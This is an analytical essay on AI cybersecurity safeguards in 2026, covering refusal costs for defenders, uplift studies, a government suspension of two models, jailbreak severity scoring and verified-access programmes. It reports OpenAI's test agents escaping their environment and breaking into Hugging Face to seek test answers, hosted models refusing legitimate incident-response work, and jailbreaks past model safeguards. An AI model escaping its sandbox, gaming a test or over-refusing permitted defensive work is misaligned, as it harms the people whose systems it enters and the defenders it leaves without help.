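The best-known case is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to test how well two of its models could hack, and the agents escaped from the test environment to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to its later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories between 10 and 13 July.

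After Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, the responders wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The company named the models in a later timeline. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". Falling back from Fable to an Opus model helps little when Opus also refuses.

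The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They say the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

A partial refusal can harm this kind of work more than its rate suggests. Suppose analysts split 17,000 events into 170 batches and a model refuses 12.2 percent of the batches. The analysis would be missing about 21 batches, probably the ones with the clearest attack commands, which the analysts most need to read. This log was also unusually confusing. In an article for SANS, Lee writes that it was full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean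 copies because it couldn't tell the test code from real rootkits.

The disclosure doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the work. A delay could have mattered, because an attacker can use a stolen password until someone discovers the theft and revokes it. But the responders might have had reason to use a local model anyway, since the log contained credentials and running GLM 5.2 themselves kept the attacker data on their systems.

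Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Others went further. David Sacks, who had criticised Anthropic's plan to slow AI development, said that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business is built around open models. Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

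Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, draws nearly the opposite lesson. She emphasises in *Guardrails Aren't Optional* that the intruding models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had removed the restrictions itself, though Hugging Face had wrongly suspected a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

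Both lessons can be right, because they concern different safeguards. Safeguards on the models under test might have prevented the break-in, while less restrictive ones on the hosted models would have helped Hugging Face investigate it. Sacks's conclusion is broader than the case supports. A provider could let a model explain attack commands that have already run but not write new ones, although the two kinds of request won't always be easy to tell apart.

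OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for vetted defenders and encouraging others to apply. This access will help defenders in the next incident if they are approved before it happens. In a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published with input from more than 50 security leaders, Lee warns that "an exception process is not a fallback".

Anthropic has since announced another approach in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Users receive particular results, such as a patch or a security alert, without direct access to the model. The company considers this much less risky because an attacker can't steer the model towards something else. The approach should be more useful to a team fixing code than to one investigating an unfamiliar attack log.

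### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of a company that sells security products, calls this friction the "safety penalty". It argues that defenders used to accept the restrictions of hosted models because those models were far better than the alternatives. It says the restrictions have since tightened, while open-weight models have closed most of the gap. Talos recommends "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation, not its supplier, decides what its AI may do.

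The argument is plausible, but Talos gives no refusal rates. Talos also states that switching to GLM 5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, which goes beyond what the company disclosed. Its claim that every refusal in a live incident "multiplies by zero" the value of an AI assistant would be true only for a team with no alternative.

A small calculation shows how much preparation matters. Suppose a hosted model completes a task in 10 minutes and an open-weight model in 15, with equally good results. A refusal wastes two minutes, after which the team switches to the open-weight model. If the hosted model refuses a share r of tasks, the average time is

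10(1 − r) + 17r = 10 + 7r minutes.

At a refusal rate of 12.2 percent, this is 10.9 minutes. Starting with the hosted model is faster than using only the open-weight model unless the hosted model refuses more than 71 percent of tasks.

If the team has no second model ready and needs two hours to do a refused task by hand, the average becomes 10 + 112r minutes, or 23.7 minutes at the same refusal rate. A team choosing in advance would do better to use the open-weight model alone if it expected refusals on more than about 4.5 percent of tasks. The time lost therefore depends on how the team handles a refusal as much as on how often refusals occur. Talos sensibly advises teams to measure their refusal rates, but they should also record the time lost.

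Preparing a second model takes time and expertise. Talos notes that buying the necessary chips can take months and that few security teams have people who can run a large model. Teams can rent computing power instead, but shared services may bring back the provider's restrictions. A gateway that automatically sends refused prompts to a local model is cheaper, but the team must then maintain two systems. Talos also suggests that an industry could share one unrestricted model, though its members would have to agree on rules for using it and would all need it at once if the whole industry were attacked. Hugging Face was able to switch quickly partly because hosting open models is its business.

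### From refusals to weaker security

The competition study measured how often models refused, and the Hugging Face case shows that refusals can obstruct a real investigation. Establishing that safeguards make security worse overall would also require evidence that refusals delay defenders significantly, that intruders can use the delay, and that the resulting damage exceeds the harm the same safeguards prevent elsewhere.

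Campbell and colleagues' methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have tested part of this, but the paper reports no result. Even a strong correlation would have been ambiguous, because a losing team would have had more malware to analyse and so would probably have met more refusals, whether or not they affected its score.

A randomised trial could separate the two. In a similar competition, organisers could give some teams a model with its normal safeguards and others the same model with fewer restrictions on defensive work. A third group could use the normal version with a tested open-weight model as backup. The main outcomes would be how long each team took to remove the attackers, how many systems it lost and how long its services stayed up. The organisers should also record what each team did after a refusal, because a team that reworded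 its request in ten seconds lost almost no time.

Suppose the time teams take to remove attackers has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and researchers want the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-minute difference. Comparing two separate groups would take about 140 teams in each. If every team instead played two similar rounds, one with each version, about 20 teams would be enough, assuming the difference between a team's two times had a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Half the teams should start with each version, because teams will improve with practice.

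A cheaper test could use the Hugging Face log. Several groups of analysts, using different models and safeguards, could investigate a copy with the passwords removed. Researchers could time them and compare their reconstructions with OpenAI's records of what its agents did. This would show how refusals affect the speed and accuracy of an investigation, but not whether a faster one would have limited the damage. To estimate the effect on overall security, the competition would also have to let attackers choose among the same models, since lifting a restriction for everyone also helps attackers.

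## Do restrictions hold back attackers?

A restriction makes computer systems safer only if attackers lose more from it than defenders do. Attackers lose little if they can get the same help elsewhere, if the help was never worth much to them, or if they can get past the restriction. Even a filter that blocks nearly every harmful request it receives may therefore prevent little harm.

### Calculating the net effect

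The harm that a restriction prevents is roughly

N × s × u × b,

where N is the number of attackers who would otherwise use the model, s is the share of them with no equal substitute, u is the uplift each one loses (measured here as extra damage), and b is the share who don't get past the restriction. To get the net effect on security, we subtract D, the protection that defenders lose.

The table works this out for an imaginary model over one year. All the inputs are invented.

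| | No comparable open-weight model | Comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who would use the model (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with no equal substitute (s) | 90% | 10% |
| Extra damage each could do with it (u) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Share who don't get past the restriction (b) | 80% | 80% |
| Harm prevented | $36 million | $4 million |
| Protection defenders lose (D) | $10 million | $6 million |
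| Net effect | +$26 million | −$2 million |

D is smaller in the second column because some defenders can use the open-weight model too. The table assumes that 60 percent of them can't, perhaps because they lack the chips or the staff to run it. If only 10 percent of defenders couldn't switch, D would be $1 million and the restriction would still help, with a net effect of +$3 million. In this example, the restriction becomes harmful once more than 40 percent of defenders can't switch. So a restriction can still be worthwhile when an open-weight model is available, depending partly on whether attackers can switch more easily than defenders.

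Multiplying averages can make a restriction look better than it is, because the most dangerous attackers are probably also the best at finding substitutes and getting past safeguards. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attackers are skilled and would each do $320,000 of extra damage, while the other 900 would each do $20,000. Forty-five percent of the skilled attackers and 95 percent of the others have no substitute, and the restriction stops 35 percent of the skilled ones and 85 percent of the others. Every average in the first column stays the same, but the harm prevented falls from $36 million to about $19.6 million, of which only about $5 million comes from stopping skilled attackers.

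Nobody has measured all of these quantities for a real restriction, though there is some evidence about each.

### How much AI helps attackers

The evidence on how much AI helps people hack changed a great deal within a year. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

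Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the differences in the trial were small enough to be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, so it seems to have helped them start attacks more than finish them.

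RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human supervisor did little except deal with stalled processes. In the earlier trial, people using a chatbot had worked on the harder challenges for up to eight hours and almost never succeeded.

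The second study had no novices and no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. But when an agent does nearly all the work, the user's skill hardly matters, so it seems a novice could now do what most participants couldn't do in 2025. The simulated targets were easier than many real ones because nobody was watching them and responding to the intrusion. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be strengthening real defenders, which a test like this doesn't measure.

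This result makes restrictions on AI in general look more valuable, but it can make a restriction on the strongest model look less valuable. The models in the second study were already public, so an attacker refused by Fable 5 could have used them for those challenges and lost nothing. For a restriction on the strongest model, u is the difference between that model and the next best one available, which is large only for attacks that the weaker models can't carry out.

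The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models and found that 17 broke into a network by themselves, but only one could carry out an entire attack. Attackers therefore have many substitutes for a restricted model if they only want a way in, but very few if they want the whole attack automated.

Contests provide weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event in which 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been better to begin with.

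Restrictions also cover biological and other weapons, where most trials have found little or no uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the studies published since 2023. Trials by RAND and Anthropic in 2024 found no significant uplift, and one by OpenAI found a mild effect at most. A 2026 trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory found no significant uplift on its main measure and a modest benefit at intermediate stages. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, also had 527 teams write plans with or without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, and the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

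Tests done entirely on a computer give larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use several models were about four times as accurate as those who couldn't. This probably overstates the help a novice would get in a laboratory, where knowing the right answer is only part of the work.

Filters on biology may still prevent some harm. A single successful attack could kill so many people that even a tiny increase in its probability would make u large. Both 2026 trials with novices also used models from about mid-2025. RAND's hacking study found little uplift from models of about that age, and its result was out of date within months.

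### How attackers use the public models

AI companies can count the attackers they catch, which gives a minimum for N. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to study. The attackers used AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous attackers are now distinguished more by how well they coordinate AI systems than by their technical skill.

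By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, including influence operations, scams and hacking groups (OpenAI, 2025). It found that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster, and that its models hadn't given them new offensive capabilities. Faster attacks can still do a lot of damage. CyberScoop, reporting on Anthropic's later cases, describes a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and says AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

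Those later cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, they all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

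We would expect this result if the strict safeguards on Fable 5 worked, but also if attackers found the cheaper models good enough or if the company had missed some cases. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of those nine months, so there was less time for misuse to occur and be found.

Attackers sometimes bypass safeguards, so safeguards can stop a much smaller share of attackers than of harmful test requests. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an unskilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten violations of their usage policies. We know about this hacker because he succeeded and was careless, so we can't tell from this case how many others gave up.

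In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups, so refusals seriously slowed about a fifth of the people using AI. That may discourage someone who is merely curious, but a determined attacker can keep trying. The models in both examples have weaker safeguards than Fable 5, so b should be higher for the newer model.

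### Open-weight substitutes and the value of delay

Uren thinks attackers can already get around restrictions by using substitute models. He notes that Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from China, came out in January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5, and that an independent evaluation found it competitive on structured security tasks. He believes the hacker in his example could now get the same automation from an open-weight model running on his own computer. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing their systems instead.

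He is persuasive about ordinary hacking but less so about the hardest attacks. The evaluation he cites found that Kimi 2.5 was worse than its American rivals at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its successor Kimi K3, whose developer published the weights in July, was still well behind when the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. In a 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

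An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by spending more on it. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks and found that they got further with more computing power. Each doubling brought roughly the same improvement, and the institute saw no sign of levelling off. A test that gives every model the same budget may therefore understate how well a weaker model could substitute for a stronger one when a well-funded group uses it.

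The usual reply to Uren is that a temporary advantage still gives defenders time to fix things. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* is pessimistic even about this, arguing that having companies' models report malicious users "could buy us a few months at best", since models that people run themselves won't report them. It also claims that smaller open models are already as good as the strongest closed ones, which the results for Kimi K3 contradict.

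But a delay of a few months could help a lot, mostly through what defenders do with the model in the meantime. Suppose a new restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in important software, and attackers will have an equally good open-weight model in four months. If defenders can use the restricted model and fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about 590 by the time attackers get theirs. If the restriction also applies to defenders, and they fix only 5 percent a month without the model, they will have fixed about 185.

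This was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies an early version of Mythos so they could find and patch flaws in their own software before hackers discovered them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the project began with 12 partners whose systems matter to American infrastructure and soon added about 40 software companies.

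Finding flaws faster helps only if somebody fixes them. In a May 2026 letter to the National Cyber Director, Rep. Latta and other lawmakers warned that AI was finding more vulnerabilities than existing public and private processes could handle (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They asked for a plan to coordinate the reports and for wider, controlled access for trusted defenders. Even a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was.

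Yearly totals of recorded and exploited flaws are easy to misread. If the number of flaws recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers exploit 1 percent of them both times, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000 even though the share stays the same. But many of the extra recorded flaws may be ones that defenders found and reported, which is the first step towards fixing them.

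We also can't tell from such totals whether restrictions have held attackers back, because we don't know how many flaws attackers would have exploited without the restrictions. Tracking the flaws that only a restricted model can find would be more informative. If attackers rarely exploited those flaws until a comparable open-weight model appeared, and often did so afterwards, the restriction probably delayed attacks.

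### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models so abruptly that everyone lost access to them, including defenders. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. It had to withdraw both three days later.

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan write that the government had approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The government suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

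The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on 11 June the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act.

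The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

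Anthropic argued from the start that the Amazon report described nothing special. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the vulnerabilities in the demonstration few, minor and previously known. After more thorough testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

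Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, the outside expert quoted earlier, also considers the technique ordinary defensive work. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, written for Luta Security, the company she founded, she adds that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at fixing code. If she and Anthropic are right, attackers already had a substitute for everything in the report, and blocking it prevented almost no harm.

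The government's stated concern was broader than the report. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, though Anthropic says the White House didn't raise this in their talks about the jailbreak. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

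The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes officials saying the company knew a jailbreak could happen, released the model anyway and then dismissed the problem. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue.

The government's case is much stronger for Mythos than for Fable. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. A foreign intelligence service would have had no equal substitute, so denying it Mythos could have prevented a great deal of harm. But Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, and the government could have had a suspicious customer cut off,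 as it apparently had done before.

It was also arguably reasonable to pause first and investigate afterwards, because on 12 June officials couldn't be sure how much the Amazon technique would unlock. A short pause might have been worthwhile even if the technique turned out to be harmless. But the suspension lasted more than two weeks, and government testers could presumably have done the most useful check within days by giving the same tasks to other public models. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already done this for the examples it had seen.

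Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

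The letter's two main claims are in tension. If several other models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, defenders could use those models too and lost little when Fable 5's version of that ability disappeared. Fable 5's filters were also blocking a good deal of security work before the suspension, as the signatories complained. Defenders must have lost more when Mythos went offline, because it had no equal and Glasswing partners were using it to find flaws in their own software. So taking Mythos offline was probably the part of the order that did the most good and the most damage, although the public argument was mainly about Fable.

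Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood "on very shaky legal ground". Export control experts also pointed out that people use these models remotely and that the export regulations don't cover remote access. Stamos and others feared that American companies would remove skills that defenders rely on from their models to avoid the same treatment.

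On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

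Fable 5 came back with the new classifier described earlier, which blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's own account, the classifier adds little security, because an attacker can use Kimi K2.7 for the same task. Its main benefit may have been helping to end the suspension, which had also interrupted the work of many people who had nothing to do with security.

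### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, meaning informational, to CJS-4, meaning critical, and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models. It gets the top score if the results match an expert's work or make experts significantly faster, with severe consequences if misused.
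2. Breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores zero.

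Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell then, before any other tool could. Finding it with a jailbroken model today gives attackers no new capability, because every scanner already detects it.

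The Amazon technique would presumably be CJS-0 as well, if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials might object that the tests covered only the flaws in the report. Weaker models could match Fable 5 on those flaws without matching everything else the technique might unlock, so assessors need to try it on harder problems before they score it CJS-0. The assessors should also be independent of the developer, which benefits from a low score.

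The criteria cover most of the attacker side of the net-security calculation. Capability gain combines uplift with the availability of substitutes, breadth adds to the uplift, and the other two criteria affect how many attackers could use the jailbreak. The scale doesn't measure what defenders would lose from the response to a jailbreak. A high score is a good reason to act quickly, but choosing between a new filter and a suspension also requires an estimate of how much legitimate work each would block.

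Scores will also fall as open-weight models improve, even if the developer fixes nothing. A jailbreak rated critical in June could be rated informational by December because anyone can download a model that does the same thing. The lower score would mean that fixing the jailbreak had become less useful, even though attackers would be better equipped.

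## Can verified access separate defenders from attackers?

Defenders and attackers can send identical requests, and a filter that uses only the request can't separate them when they do. Verified access adds information about who is asking. The developer vets people or organisations and gives those it approves a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that giving dual-use answers only to verified users would let a developer refuse fewer legitimate users and help fewer harmful ones. The proposal is high-level and leaves open how well the vetting would have to work.

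Suppose 10,000 people ask for a working exploit and 1,000 of them are attackers. A verification programme approves 60 percent of the defenders and 1 percent of the attackers, or 5,400 defenders and 10 attackers. Attackers then make up about 0.18 percent of the approved group and 22 percent of everyone else. If helping an attacker is 99 times as bad as blocking a defender, then under the threshold rule for filters the developer should block any request that is more than 1 percent likely to be harmful. The developer should therefore refuse all 10,000 people if it has no verification programme, but with one it can help the approved group and refuse the rest.

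Verified access doesn't fully solve the problem, since 3,600 defenders still get no help. If helping an attacker is 999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1 percent and even the approved group is too risky. This is a good reason to have several tiers, requiring stricter proof for more dangerous help.

### Applying for access

Anthropic's programme for security work has had three tiers since October. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

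| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |

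Nobody needs approval to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts with the public models. A small penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access would go through these steps:

1. An administrator applies from the firm's Enterprise or API account, gives its business registration number and shows a physical government photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie.
2. The firm confirms that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and outbound connections, and uses sign-in methods that resist phishing.
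3. It proves that it does this kind of work. A recent credit for a publicly recorded vulnerability is enough. Without that or an equivalent credential, the firm needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.
4. While Anthropic reviews the application, the firm gets Defense Access if it qualifies for that. If Anthropic turns it down, it can reapply after seven days.
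5. After approval, an administrator puts the named testers in a separate workspace and switches the access on. If the firm exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses access until the number comes down.
6. The firm applies again for permission to work on clients' systems, which takes about another week. Its clients may receive finished reports or patches but can't prompt the model or see its raw output.

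The last step matters a lot for a firm that only tests other people's systems. If the target times are met, the firm would wait about three weeks before using the new access for a client.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology filters also stay on. Anthropic keeps data on members' use to look for misuse, and by default, people review the cases its automated systems flag.

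### How the programmes differ

OpenAI calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak and offers a Blue tier for defensive work such as malware analysis and a Red tier for advanced security assessments. The two companies set the boundary between their tiers differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tier open to an individual applicant | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Newest models with fewer restrictions at that tier | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
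| Work for clients | With separate approval | Not under Daybreak, but OpenAI has a separate partner programme |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero retention |

An independent researcher therefore gets access to Anthropic's strongest line of models for defensive work. With OpenAI, the same person gets fewer refusals only on somewhat older models, because OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless an organisation has Red access. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, requires a further approval beyond Red access.

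Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Mythos, is more exclusive. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, existing members will move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews other applicants for that tier together with the US government.

Biology has separate programmes. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Biologists can use it to avoid Fable 5's filter. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. A biologist working alone would presumably have trouble meeting the affiliation requirement.

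### What Glasswing found and fixed

The clearest benefits went to members that searched their own software. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These are large increases, though the model may not account for all of them, since the companies may also have searched harder than before.

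Anthropic also does its own scanning of open-source software, and this is the only part of the work that outsiders can follow in detail. The counts below come from its disclosure dashboard, updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
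| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't follow strictly from one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks Glasswing's results are poor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his count from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 217 vulnerabilities as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure".

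That comparison gives a fix rate of 0.6 percent, but it includes flaws that maintainers can't fix because nobody has told them about them. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent (217) by Garrity's count and 12 percent (629) by Anthropic's. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to Garrity's count including only ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

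The trend also depends on which count is used. Garrity found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between September and November. But his September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gave the dashboard's total as 421 patches. That total then rose by 208 in about two months, so fixing was slow but hadn't stalled.

Garrity also reads the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was holding them back. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings, so the number doesn't support his reading. Eighteen flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them are better evidence for it. The duplicates are still a problem, because Anthropic found that it had reported many of them, so some maintainers had to deal with the same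 bug twice.

### Why finding outruns fixing

A company can search for flaws faster by running more copies of a model, but people must still reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a patch that doesn't break anything and release it. In the same two months, the dashboard gained 11,813 possible flaws and 208 patches, or about 57 possible flaws per patch. The Indian Express reports that a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

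Mistakes and exaggerated warnings add to the work. The outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they reviewed only 17 percent of the total. "Real" also includes bugs that a maintainer may see no reason to fix. Claude rated 91.5 percent of one set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, had published the status of 34 reports from Anthropic, of which 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting a verdict.

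Some of the flaws were still very serious. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes one in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, but a count of fixes gives that patch the same weight as one for a trivial bug.

VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this to mean the danger was overstated. He may be right, but we would expect the same result if defenders had fixed the dangerous flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project.

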